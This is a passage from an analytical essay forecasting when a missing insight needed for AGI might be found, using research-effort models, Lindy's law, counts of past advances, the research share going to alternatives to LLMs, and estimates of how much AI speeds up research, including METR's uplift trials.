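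It's also unclear whose effort to count. The number of papers has grown by about 11% a year, but the total staff of the leading labs has grown two- to threefold a year. If we measure effort by a workforce that triples every year, there are about 110 trials a year instead of 10.5. Erdil and colleagues point out that narrow measures of a new field often grow much faster than broad ones because they start from a small base. The narrow measure makes sense if only the big labs can test the missing idea, and the broad one if a small university group could find it. No workforce can triple every year for long, because after ten years it would be 59,000 times as large.

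Finally, the field has grown rapidly partly because its progress attracted researchers. Davidson notes that his model ignores this growth as evidence of how well the earlier research went.

### When the boom in inputs ends

In 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (2025), Benjamin Todd argued that better AI requires exponential growth in both investment and the research workforce, and that at current rates both start to hit limits around 2030. After the training runs he expected by 2028, another tenfold increase would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and could raise AI chips' share of US electricity from about 4% to 40%. The research workforce would also have to keep doubling every one to three years, and the supply of talented people would run out. Todd concluded that either AGI arrives by about 2030 or progress slows markedly, and he expected a slowdown to make the discovery of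 a new AI paradigm less likely too.

The fourth row of the table shows how large that effect could be in the effort model. Effort in that row grows by 50% a year to 2030 and then stays level. The yearly chance of finding the insight rises from about 7% in 2027 to 10% in 2030, then falls to 3% by 2036. It falls even though effort in 2036 is still five times its 2026 level, because that effort adds a much smaller percentage to the total and six more years without success have lowered the estimate.

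If the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then levels off, Davidson's model gives a 67% chance that AGI takes more than 150 years from the start of the field, and a 41% chance that it takes more than 1.2 million years.

Todd's conclusion would not hold in two cases. In the first, which he allows for, AI becomes good enough to do the work of the missing researchers, so effort keeps growing after the supply of people runs short. In the second, the missing insight doesn't get harder to find. If every researcher-year has the same chance of finding it, a workforce that stays at five times today's size keeps the yearly chance at five times today's level for as long as the search goes on.

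## Past intervals between major machine learning advances

A forecaster can also look at the time between past major advances in machine learning. The record is short and people disagree about which advances belong on it, but it is the most direct evidence of how often researchers find an idea as big as the one that may be missing.

In his May 2026 essay on new paradigms, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten listed the landmark discoveries on the road to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots:

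- 1950s: neural networks
- 1967: the multi-layer perceptron, a network with extra layers between its input and its output
- 2010: modern deep learning, which trains networks with many layers
- 2017: the transformer and the LLM
- 2022: chatbots, and the method of training them on people's ratings of their answers
- 2024: chain of thought, in which a model reasons step by step before it answers

Alexander uses the list to ask how far back AGI would branch off from LLMs. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. Critics of LLMs such as Yann LeCun usually think the field went wrong at the transformer. If so, AGI needs a new advance about as big as the transformer, which is nine years old. If the field went wrong earlier, AGI needs an advance as big as deep learning, which is sixteen years old. By Lindy's law, the median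 wait would be nine more years in the first case and sixteen in the second.

### The rule behind the dates

To get more than a median out of Lindy's law, suppose that the wait has lasted T years and that today is a random moment within it. The share of the whole wait that has already passed is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The wait has more than t years left to run only if that share is below T/(T + t), so

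P(still waiting after t more years) = T/(T + t)

The astrophysicist Richard Gott used this argument in 1969, when he visited the Berlin Wall. The wall was eight years old, and he predicted that it would last between 2.66 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later.

If a wait has already lasted T years, the chance that it ends within t more years is t/(T + t). That chance reaches 25% at t = T/3 and 75% at t = 3T, which are Gott's two numbers.

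| Next advance as big as | Years elapsed | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander's figures of three and five years are in the 25% column. He points out that people who expect LLMs to become AGI think it will take about that long, which is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a missing insight guarantees decades of safety. But the table also gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance arrives after 2053, which Alexander doesn't mention.

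### How optimistic Lindy's law is

Lindy's law is a special case of a formula that Davidson developed for Open Philanthropy. The formula gives the probability of success in the next m trials after n failures as m/(N − 1 + n + m), where 1/N is the probability of success on the first trial. As 1/N approaches 1, the formula becomes m/(n + m), which is Lindy's law. With yearly trials, using Lindy's law therefore amounts to having been almost certain in 2017 that the next transformer-sized advance would come within a year.

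Nobody had grounds for that belief, and it changes the forecast a lot when only nine years have passed. The chance of the advance arriving within ten more years is 53% under Lindy's law and 26% with N = 20. The time until the chance reaches 25% rises from three years under Lindy's law to more than nine with N = 20.

The rule will always give optimistically early dates to people who apply it soon after a breakthrough. Someone who applied it in 2018, one year after the transformer, would have given an 89% chance of an equally big advance by 2026, or 29% with N = 20. By Alexander's own count, that advance hasn't come, though a single miss at 89% doesn't refute the rule.

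Toby Ord's *The Lindy Effect* (2023) derives Lindy's law by assuming that the hazard rate is constant but unknown, and equally likely to be anything between zero and some maximum. The forecast comes close to Lindy's law once the wait has lasted so long that an advance would almost certainly have come already if the hazard rate were near the maximum. If the highest plausible rate in 2017 was 10% a year, nine years is too short a wait for the law to apply, and the chance of an advance in the next ten years is 32%.

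The argument for using the law anyway is that the alternatives require knowledge nobody has. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander recommends it for cases of true ignorance and gives the example of a person who knows nothing about geysers but reads on a sign when one last erupted. If that was ten minutes ago, another eruption within the hour is likely, but if it was 100,000 years ago, the person shouldn't expect one in the next hour.

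Ord proves that using the elapsed time as the estimate of the remaining time gives a figure that is too high exactly as often as it is too low, whatever process is at work, provided that people make their estimates evenly throughout the wait. The estimate can still be bad. If you guess that everyone you meet will live for as many more years as they already have, you will be wrong by decades about most babies and most pensioners, even though your overestimates and underestimates balance. The rule passes tests partly because its ranges are so wide. Gott gave 95% ranges for the 44 plays running on Broadway on the day his paper appeared, and all 42 that had closed by 2016 fell inside them. For the next transformer-sized advance, the same method gives a 95% range of 12 weeks to 351 years.

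Alexander thinks his dates are, if anything, too late. Ideas may get harder to find, but fields also gain researchers, and he thinks the two effects usually cancel, leaving the time between advances roughly constant. AI has gained researchers unusually fast and will soon have AI systems doing research too, so he calls Lindy's law a "useful upper bound" on the wait.

In Ord's mathematics, if the hazard rises in proportion to the time since 2017 and only its scale is unknown, the chance of still waiting becomes the square of T/(T + t). Ord also discusses a model from the writer Nassim Taleb that gives much longer waits. In it, a quantity such as a company's health drifts up and down at random until it runs out. A field that moved towards and away from the missing idea with no overall direction would behave the same way.

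| Assumption, with nine years elapsed | Median wait | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rises in proportion to time since 2017, scale unknown | 3.7 years | 78% |
| Lindy's law | 9 years | 53% |
| Hazard constant but unknown, at most 10% a year | 20 years | 32% |
| Random drift | 27 years | 31% |
| Davidson's formula with N = 20 | 28 years | 26% |

Lindy's law gives an upper bound on the wait only if the growth of the field outweighs the rule's optimistic assumption about the initial yearly chance of a discovery. If that chance was low to begin with, it can double and the wait can still be longer than the nine years Lindy's law suggests.

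### Other estimates of the interval

Some forecasters have estimated the interval from the history of AI. One alignment researcher argued in 2022 that deep learning was about one transformer-sized shift away from human-level AI. The researcher reasoned that a system that improved on the models of 2020 to 2022 as much as those models had improved on pre-transformer ones would be at least human-level.

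This researcher estimated that earlier waves of excitement about AI had lasted 10 to 15 years before a new paradigm replaced them, but the transformer arrived about five years into the deep learning wave. Another five years had passed by 2022, so the next shift seemed due or slightly late. The researcher added that another year or two without one would be a reason to expect a much longer wait. Four years have now passed, so that reason applies unless the reasoning models of 2024 count as the shift.

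Suppose that in 2017 a forecaster gave even odds to shifts coming every 5 years or every 12.5 years on average. After nine years without a shift, the odds are about three to one in favour of the slower rate. The chance of a shift within the next ten years is still 63%, because even the slower rate makes one more likely than not in that time.

In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that massive, trend-breaking breakthroughs in AI happen "more like every 10 years than every couple of years". The figure is a rough impression and applies specifically to progress towards automating software engineering. He gives it as part of an argument against expecting such a breakthrough by 2027. One breakthrough every ten years implies about a 10% chance each year, or a 65% chance within ten years.

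Greenblatt doesn't tie his rate to any amount of research, but one reader of the post assumed it applied to the research levels of 2010 to 2020. The reader then adjusted it for today's larger workforce, the newcomers' lower average experience, and help from AI. The reader estimated that a gradual improvement over five years would bring the next breakthrough in 4 to 6 years instead of 8 to 12. The adjustment is sensible in principle, but the reader had no data on any of its three parts.

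### Changing the list

All of these estimates depend on which advances a person counts. To see how much, suppose that the field made k advances in the last E years at a constant but unknown rate, and that the forecaster begins with no idea of even the order of magnitude of that rate. The chance of no further advance in the next t years is then

(E/(E + t))ᵏ

Lindy's law is the case where k is 1 and E is 9. It is optimistic because it effectively counts the transformer as a success within the nine years after it.

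| Advances counted | Period | Number | Years per advance | Chance of another within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's list after deep learning | 2010–2026 | 3 | 5.3 | 77% |
| The same, plus attention (2014) | 2010–2026 | 4 | 4.0 | 86% |
| The transformer only | 2010–2026 | 1 | 16 | 38% |
| Deep learning and the transformer | 1967–2026 | 2 | 29.5 | 27% |
| The same, plus backpropagation (1986) and the LSTM (1997) | 1967–2026 | 4 | 14.8 | 47% |

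Attention, the transformer's central mechanism, was already important in machine translation three years before the transformer. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train nearly all neural networks, and the LSTM, the leading network for language before the transformer, are at least as important as some entries on Alexander's list.

The highest percentages are the chances of another advance as big as attention or chain of thought. If AGI needs something as big as the transformer, the third and fourth rows are more relevant, but they rest on one or two events. A rate calculated from a long list of modest advances doesn't apply to advances as big as deep learning.

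Hindsight shapes these lists too. Alexander listed the discoveries that led to LLMs because he wanted to explain LLMs. A similar list written in 1995 would have covered the discoveries that led to whatever looked best then, probably with different entries. Advances also look bigger when they are recent. Someone writing in 2060 may not give chatbots and chain of thought separate entries, just as Alexander lists nothing between 1967 and 2010.

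Dating advances is also a problem because people often invent an idea long before anyone recognises its importance. The ideas behind deep learning came largely from the 1970s and 1980s, but they began to work only around 2010, when there was enough data and computing power. Alexander therefore dates deep learning by its recognition, in 2010, but the transformer by its publication, in 2017. Transformer models took another two or three years to look impressive. If we count from 2020 instead, Lindy's law gives a median wait of six years and a 63% chance of another advance within ten years.

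In cryptography, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman get the credit for showing in 1976 how two strangers can agree on a secret key while someone listens in. Ralph Merkle had already found a cruder method, which hardly anyone understood or liked, and British intelligence had found a method and kept it secret.

If a major advance takes three years to recognize, nobody can yet tell whether the missing insight was found in the last three years. So only about six of the nine years since the transformer count as years without it. In Davidson's formula with N = 20, using six years instead of nine raises the chance of finding the insight within ten years only from 26% to 29%.

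### Jumps in other technologies

Machine learning has so few big advances to count that another approach is to look at how often other technologies made sudden leaps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends, including the speed of messages across the Atlantic, the height of buildings and the energy of explosives. It measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. By this measure, nuclear weapons advanced the energy released per weight of explosive by about 7,000 years.

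The researchers found ten events that clearly broke from the earlier trend and were each worth more than a century of progress. About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump. The trends averaged about one jump per thousand years, so the chance of one in the next ten years is about 1%. They chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so they treat their results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are.

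In a rougher count of 50 technologies, from ceramics to radar, another forecaster found a plausible big jump in 12, or 24%. A critic accepted about four of the 12 as sudden leaps in something people had been trying to improve: nuclear weapons, printing, rockets and probably aluminium. In several other cases, such as the first aeroplane, there was little or nothing earlier to improve on. The 24% also covers each technology's whole history, so the chance of a jump in any particular decade is far lower.

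Insights often don't show up as jumps in performance, so these numbers don't show that a missing insight would take a long time to find. AI Impacts found that AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that convinced many researchers to take up deep learning, improved on earlier systems by less than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, though AI Impacts had only two years of earlier contest results for comparison. The rating of the best chess program also never jumped by as much as ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018.

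An insight can also change the speed of progress without causing a large jump. After the printing press, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43. A missing insight might similarly change the rate of progress in a way that people only notice some years later. The 1% figure is therefore reasonable for a sudden leap to AGI but poor for the discovery of the idea behind it.

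### Many small steps

Some researchers reject the idea of an interval between big advances, because they think progress in machine learning comes from many small improvements. Their main example is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants cut the training time by a factor of 15 using 21 separate innovations, which changed nearly every part of the model.

The transformer looks less like a single leap given that it combined attention with several other ideas, some of them years old. Half a year after it appeared, researchers published smooth scaling laws for the LSTM, an older architecture, showing that its errors also fell predictably with more data. On a graph of language models' errors over time, the transformer's arrival appears at most as a change of slope.

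A common argument is that steady improvement in performance can hide a change in the underlying technology. Cars, for example, didn't come from improving horses, but for a while they were only a little better than horses. A new approach typically starts out worse than the old one and stays obscure while a few people improve it. Most other people notice it only when it becomes slightly better, so the best available performance rises smoothly even though one technology has replaced another.

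Both sides can be right, but the design is what matters for forecasting how long a missing insight would take to find. If LLMs can't reach AGI, their smooth improvement doesn't help, and someone still has to find another approach.

A long wait means different things under the two views. If the next transformer-sized shift consists of 20 small steps, and researchers complete an average of two a year, the shift takes about ten years, usually between 8 and 12, and after nine years it is probably close. Under Lindy's law, nine years of waiting is a reason to expect nine more. The small-steps view doesn't give a date either, since nobody knows how many steps are left, but under it a long wait doesn't have to mean that the problem is hard.

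### Whether the intervals have shortened

Much of the apparent rapid acceleration on Alexander's list comes from the choice of entries. The gaps after 1967 are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. If we add backpropagation and the LSTM, and drop the two entries after the transformer as too small, the gaps become 19, 11, 13 and 7 years, and nine years have passed since the transformer without another entry. The gaps still shorten somewhat, but less than one would expect from the growth in the number of researchers.

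If research effort has grown at Davidson's 11% a year, the field produced everything up to and including the transformer with 39% of its effort to date. It has since put in about one and a half times as much effort without producing anything as big. Big ideas may have become harder to find, or most of the new researchers may have been improving LLMs instead of looking for a replacement. The next big idea may also already exist without anyone having recognised it.

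In Redwood Research's post, Greenblatt gives a reason to expect big breaks from the trend to become rarer as a field grows. When thousands of people each contribute a little, progress is steadier and any one discovery is a smaller part of it. He adds that this argument is weaker if most progress comes from a few discoveries, as may be the case in research.

How much growth in research effort shortens the wait depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. We can apply Lindy's law to the research effort since 2017 instead of to the years since then. If each 1% rise in total effort is equally likely to produce the advance, steady growth of 11% a year gives the same 53% chance within ten years as before. This agrees with Alexander's claim that growth in effort and the increasing difficulty of finding ideas cancel out. If every researcher-year is equally likely to produce the advance, the chance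 is 75%. If ideas get harder to find as in the first case, but AI makes research effort grow by 50% a year, the chance is 76%. All three figures are optimistic because Lindy's law is.

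## How much research looks outside current methods

Counting all AI research as part of the search for a missing insight makes the search look bigger than it is. Someone who makes a language model 5% cheaper to train is doing AI research, but if language models lack the idea that AGI needs, this work may do little to find it. Define the search share, s, as the fraction of research effort that goes into looking for different methods. Then

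search effort = s × total effort

Suppose s, the share of total effort spent on search, was 50% in 2017, and total effort has since grown by Davidson's 11% a year. Total effort in 2026 is then 2.56 times its 2017 level. If s has fallen to 20%, search effort is only 2% higher than in 2017.

In the effort model, a trial is a 1% rise in all the effort so far. If a tenth of all research has always gone into the search, a 1% rise in total research is also a 1% rise in the search. The size of s therefore doesn't affect the forecast as long as s stays constant, but a rise or fall in s does.

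Searching and improving also overlap. In an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, Hassabis said that AGI probably needs one or two more big innovations, but that large models like today's will certainly be a key part of it. If so, some work on language models also helps the search. One way to allow for this is to count a year of language-model work as some fraction of a year of searching. If s is 10% and that fraction is a tenth, search effort is 19% of the total. Doubling s to 20% raises search effort to 28%, an increase of about half.

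Others would put the fraction near zero. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that the ideas AGI needs come from deep context and long struggle, and that most people never have one in their lives. Benson-Tilsen also argues that OpenAI and similar companies aren't working on these ideas, so making their research three times faster would do little to find them.

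### Whether language models crowded out the search

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, said in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*). New Savanna (2024) quotes him as saying that OpenAI caused the leading labs to stop publishing their best research, and that it set off a burst of excitement about LLMs that "sucked the oxygen out of the room". The excitement lowers s by drawing research away from other methods. The secrecy makes each searcher less productive, because people repeat experiments that others have already done in private.

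Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's AI chief, sees LLMs as essentially a dead end. According to Brown University (2026), he said that companies had invested hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that LLMs would reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in November 2025 that companies loved making models bigger because it was a low-risk way to spend money, so everyone started to do the same thing. Calcalist also reports that he thinks this period is ending and the field is returning to an "age of research". If he is right, s has already begun to rise.

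All three have founded companies that benefit if investors believe the field has neglected new ideas. They may have founded the companies because they believe this themselves.

Counts of papers confirm that attention moved quickly to LLMs. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on their limits, found that by late 2024 they featured in over 75% of the papers at ACL, the main conference on language processing, and in over 30% of a broader sample of preprints. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts about 1,296 papers on LLMs at major AI conferences in 2025, more than on any other topic in any year. Only a year earlier, LLMs had overtaken reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

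Work on other methods can keep growing even as its share falls. In the same count, reinforcement learning and graph neural networks, which learn from data about connections, grew steadily while LLMs quickly overtook them. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), a separate analysis of more than 100,000 papers from 2020 to 2025, found that work on graph-based methods was levelling off.

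None of these counts measures s, because they sort papers by topic, not aim. A paper that proposes a replacement for the transformer and tests it on text may count as LLM research, while a paper on spotting tumours in scans does not. So the 30% figure doesn't imply that the other 70% of the preprints were looking for another route to AGI. About a third of the LLM papers in *LLLMs* deal with the models' limitations, and some of that work may help show what is missing. The counts also leave out research that the leading labs don't publish.

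### Exploratory research at the large labs

The labs' own figures sound much higher. In late 2025 Hassabis said on Google DeepMind's podcast that about half of the company's effort went into scaling and half into innovation, and that he expected AGI to need both. He didn't say what counted as innovation. A month or so later he told Kantrowitz that scaling up current ideas "also involves innovation", and he spoke separately of "blue sky ideas for new architectures". The innovation half may include a lot of work on improving current methods, so half is best read as an upper limit on s at Google DeepMind.

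In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, rank about 300 projects every month or two and allocate computing power according to the ranking. The research organisation has about 500 people. Chen said that exploration gets more computing power than training the finished model does. That fits the estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's research computing went on final training runs in 2024, but it is little help in estimating s, because the other nine tenths include every experiment aimed at making the next LLM slightly better.

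The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports, based on accounts from ten current and former employees, that OpenAI moved resources from experimental work to the LLMs behind ChatGPT. It also reports that researchers who didn't work on LLMs often had their requests for computing power turned down, or got too little to test their ideas properly. Chen rejected this, saying that long-term, foundational research still got the majority of OpenAI's computing power and investment, with hundreds of projects on questions beyond any single product.

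Both accounts could be accurate. Long-term research on LLMs is foundational by Chen's description, and it isn't a search for a different method.

One case in the article bears directly on the missing insight. Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, wanted to work on continual learning, but people close to him said that OpenAI's leaders refused his requests for more staff and computing power. Pachocki reportedly disagreed with Tworek's particular approach and thought the existing LLM architecture was more promising. Tworek left in January 2026 after seven years, and said in Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* that he had found it hard to keep doing high-risk, pioneering work there. Rejecting one approach to continual learning doesn't mean giving up on the problem, though, and Hassabis told Kantrowitz that Google DeepMind was working very hard on it.

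### Companies founded to pursue other methods

Some people who leave the big labs start companies, and investors have become eager to fund them. A company built around a research idea with no product yet is usually called a neolab. Rojas (2026), in *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*, gives a June 2026 count of more than 40 neolabs that have raised over $40 billion since 2024. A narrower count in the same paper includes 29 neolabs, founded since June 2024, that have raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% of neolabs sell anything.

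Some of them are clearly part of the search:

- **AMI Labs**, LeCun's company, raised $1.03 billion, according to Quartz. It wants to build "world models", which Fortune (2025) describes as systems that understand physics, keep a lasting memory and plan complex actions. It publishes its research and isn't trying to compete with the chatbot makers, according to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong*.
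- **Ndea**, co-founded by Chollet, works on program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that explains the data. At its launch in January 2025 the team compared the state of program synthesis to that of deep learning in 2012, and most labs treated it as one small piece of the puzzle, as The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI* reports. The company now wants to replace the curves that neural networks fit to data with the simplest possible symbolic models. Chollet gives this a 10–15% chance of working, according to Summify's *François Chollet*, a summary of an interview from March 2026.

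Other cases are harder to classify. Flapping Airplanes has a couple of dozen staff and raised $1 billion in October 2026, at four times its January valuation. It wants to train large models on less data, which is another candidate for the missing ability. But it also works on software that keeps chips busy, and a co-founder described the goal as getting the most out of chips and data. Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever's company, has published nothing since it started in 2024, so outsiders can't tell what it is searching for. Thinking Machines Lab already has products and more than $100 million in annual revenue. The French company Arlequin AI raised €28 million in September 2026 for an architecture beyond LLMs, but *France’s Arlequin AI raises €28m to build alternative AI architecture* (Butcher, 2026) describes a tool for analysing very large datasets in defence and security. Arlequin isn't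 looking for AGI, though it could find something important by accident.

The neolabs' $40 billion since 2024 is at least $16 billion a year. The Irish Times puts expected AI investment in 2026 at €520 billion (about $615 billion), so the neolabs get roughly 3% of the money. Their share of research is probably higher, because much of the total pays for data centres that serve customers. Their share of researchers could be higher still. If forty neolabs employed thirty researchers each, they would have 1,200, more than twice as many as OpenAI had in late 2025.

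### What a stall would change

The optimistic view is that s is low because LLMs are still improving, and that s would rise sharply if LLMs stopped improving. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that labs won't risk a new paradigm while more computing power still produces better models. If that ends, he expects "a few months of confusion" while the labs try out proposals they already have, after which progress would continue from where it left off.

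OpenAI's ranking must leave a long list of projects that never got enough computing power for a fair test, and a stall would free a lot of computing power that could be used to test them. A stall would also change labs' incentives. One reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that a model that keeps learning after release isn't worth much to a lab that replaces its model every couple of months. Such a model would be worth much more if new models stopped being better than old ones.

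Abram Demski, who debated Benson-Tilsen, thinks the labs aren't too locked into their methods to innovate when returns fall. He was persuaded by the second of two changes OpenAI made to its training. The early GPT models learned only to predict text, so the quality of human writing limited them. In November 2022 OpenAI added chat training, which rewards answers that people prefer, and the limit became people's ability to tell good answers from bad ones. In September 2024 it added reasoning training, which rewards the model for solving problems whose answers a computer can check, so training on those problems no longer depends on human judgement.

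OpenAI also tried a new approach without waiting for progress to stall. Chen said that when the company bet on reasoning, more than two years before December 2025, the existing training was working well and the bet was very unpopular.

But both changes added a stage of training to the same kind of model. They are good evidence that labs will find and adopt additions to LLMs, but much weaker evidence that they would adopt a replacement, because that would mean giving up tools and skills they have spent years building. Tworek's departure also suggests that OpenAI had less patience for unpopular bets in 2026 than in 2023.

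Alexander's "few months" depends on the right idea already being among the shelved proposals. If it isn't, a stall only starts a bigger search for it. The proposals available in 2030, say, will be the ones people are working on now, so a low s today makes a quick recovery less likely.

The effort model gives a rough idea of how much a change in s matters. The table uses the same illustrative insight as before, with N = 20 and a start in 2017. It assumes s was 50% until 2017. In every row but the first, s then falls to about 20% by 2026, just fast enough to keep search effort constant. Total effort grows by 11% a year except where a row gives a different rate.

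| Search share | Chance of finding the insight by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|
| Never fell, and stays at 50% | 37% |
| Stays at 20% after 2026 | 32% |
| Keeps falling, so search effort stays level | 22% |
| Returns to 50% at the start of 2027 | 46% |
| Returns to 50% at the start of 2030 | 44% |
| Returns to 50% at the start of 2030, but total effort halves then and stays there | 29% |

A share of research outside current methods that fell and recovered gives a better chance of finding the insight than one that never fell. A neglected search has used up fewer of its easy ideas and has fewer failures to count against it, so each new year of work adds more. This fits Chollet's position. He thinks LLMs held the field back and that the same money spent on neglected approaches, such as genetic algorithms, could bring comparable breakthroughs, yet he expects AGI by about 2030.

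The table leaves out the possibility that someone has already found the idea but it isn't being used. If there is a 30% chance both that this is true and that a stall at the end of 2029 would quickly lead researchers to the idea, the 44% rises to about 61%.

The evidence on s is thin. It is probably below half even at Google DeepMind, and it could be a few percent across the industry if we count only work on replacing LLMs. It almost certainly fell between 2022 and 2024. The money going to neolabs suggests it has risen somewhat since, without a stall. In an April 2026 interview transcribed by Versolexis, Hassabis described the returns to scaling as still substantial but lower than at the start. He expected labs that can invent new algorithmic ideas to gain a growing advantage over the next few years, which gives the other labs a reason to raise s gradually.

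A sudden stall would be riskier for the search, because the same investors fund the search. Demski notes that if they lost confidence, AI companies would have to rely on income from their current products. In the last row of the table, the share returns to 50% but the total halves, and the chance of finding the insight is slightly lower than if s had stayed at 20%.

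## How much current AI speeds up research

The effort model counts AI's help as extra research effort, so a forecaster has to estimate how much AI adds. At Anthropic, the best estimate in late 2026 is that models improve about twice as fast as they used to, and anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast is plausible. The range is wide because nobody can observe how fast the same lab would have moved without AI, so forecasters have to infer it from the share of tasks that AI does and how much research depends on computing power.

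### From faster tasks to faster researchers

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, holds that the parts of a job that don't speed up limit the speed-up of the whole. If AI takes over a fraction f of researchers' tasks and people spend all their time on the rest, research labour goes

1/(1 − f)

times faster. Anthropic ran into this limit in 2026, as the company explains in *When AI builds itself*. Once Claude was producing far more code than before, the people who reviewed the code became the bottleneck.

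In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa of METR put f between 0.25 and 0.5 for January 2026, which gives an uplift of 1.33 to 2. He calls his inputs educated guesses, taken from other forecasters' models and from asking around.

The uplift rises slowly at first and then steeply as f increases. Raising f from 0.25 to 0.5 takes the uplift from 1.33 to 2, so a lab can hand half its work to AI and notice only a modest change. Raising f from 0.9 to 0.95 takes the uplift from 10 to 20.

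Amdahl's law also assumes that no task can substitute for another, which is probably too strict. A researcher who can easily run fifty experiments has less need to think hard about which five to run. The AI Futures Project's model, which Kwa set out to simplify, allows a little substitution between coding tasks. If the same degree of substitution held between coding and the rest of a researcher's work, and coding took half the week, AI that made coding instantaneous would multiply the researcher's output by 2.8, compared with 2 under Amdahl's law.

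### Adding computing power

Faster researchers still have to wait for chips. Forecasters often describe this with a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs:

research output = labour^α × compute^ζ

Here compute means the computing power available for experiments, and α (alpha) and ζ (zeta) set how strongly output responds to each input. If α is 0.25, a 1% rise in labour raises output by about 0.25%. With the same number of chips, doubling labour speeds up research by a factor of 2^0.25, or about 1.19, and ten times the labour gives a factor of about 1.78.

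Kwa assumes that α makes up between 0.12 and 0.35 of the sum of the two exponents, and that the sum is between 0.8 and 1. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has suggested 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. The choice matters a great deal:

| Labour multiplied by | α = 0.12 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.35 | α = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.09 | 1.19 | 1.27 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.78 | 2.24 | 3.55 |
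| 100 | 1.74 | 3.16 | 5.01 | 12.6 |

The two forecasters disagree partly because they count different things as labour. Kwa's February model treats AI's help like extra staff, while Greenblatt's exponent applies to the same researchers working faster. Making ten people twice as fast helps more than hiring ten more, because extra staff duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. Current AI does some of both, since an assistant that writes a researcher's code in a minute makes that person faster, but a thousand agents trying variations in parallel are more like a thousand new employees.

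Cobb–Douglas also has an odd property, which is that enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. The AI Futures Project's model uses a more general formula, in which labour and compute substitute less well:

research output = (a × labour^ρ + (1 − a) × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number a is the weight on labour. As ρ (rho) approaches zero, the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas, and the further ρ falls below zero, the less one input can make up for a shortage of the other. The model's median value for ρ is −0.15. With that value, a = 0.25 and a fixed number of chips, doubling labour speeds up research by a factor of 1.18, ten times the labour by 1.66, and a hundred times by 2.4. The speed-up can't exceed 6.8, however much labour is added.

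One of the model's developers defended this choice on the grounds that, under Cobb–Douglas, infinite compute would produce infinite progress even with a fixed number of researchers. Kwa replied that this isn't so implausible, and that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period he forecasts. The disagreement hardly matters for today's AI, since 1.18 and 1.19 are practically the same, but it starts to matter if AI multiplies labour a hundredfold.

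### Timing programmers

The most direct way to measure how much AI speeds up work is to time people working with and without it. METR did this with experienced open-source programmers between February and June 2025. The programmers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when programmers were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

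That result is now mainly of historical interest. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, and reported the results in February 2026 (METR 2026). Ten of the original programmers took part again, and AI cut their time per task by 18%, an uplift of 1.22. For the 47 newcomers, AI cut it by 4%, an uplift of 1.04, which matches the figure Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound. Both confidence intervals include the possibility that AI made people slower.

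By the time of METR's trial, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, although METR paid $50 an hour and let them choose their own tasks. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks that AI helps most, and METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound and a poor guide to the true size of the effect.

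Surveys don't have this problem, but they depend on people's impressions. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast a factor of 2.5 for March 2027. METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group, possibly because they remembered how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been.

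Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it. The company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) criticized a different Anthropic staff survey, which the company had used in its February risk report, for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR thought the results were little evidence about the overall level of risk.

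### Why lines of code overstate progress

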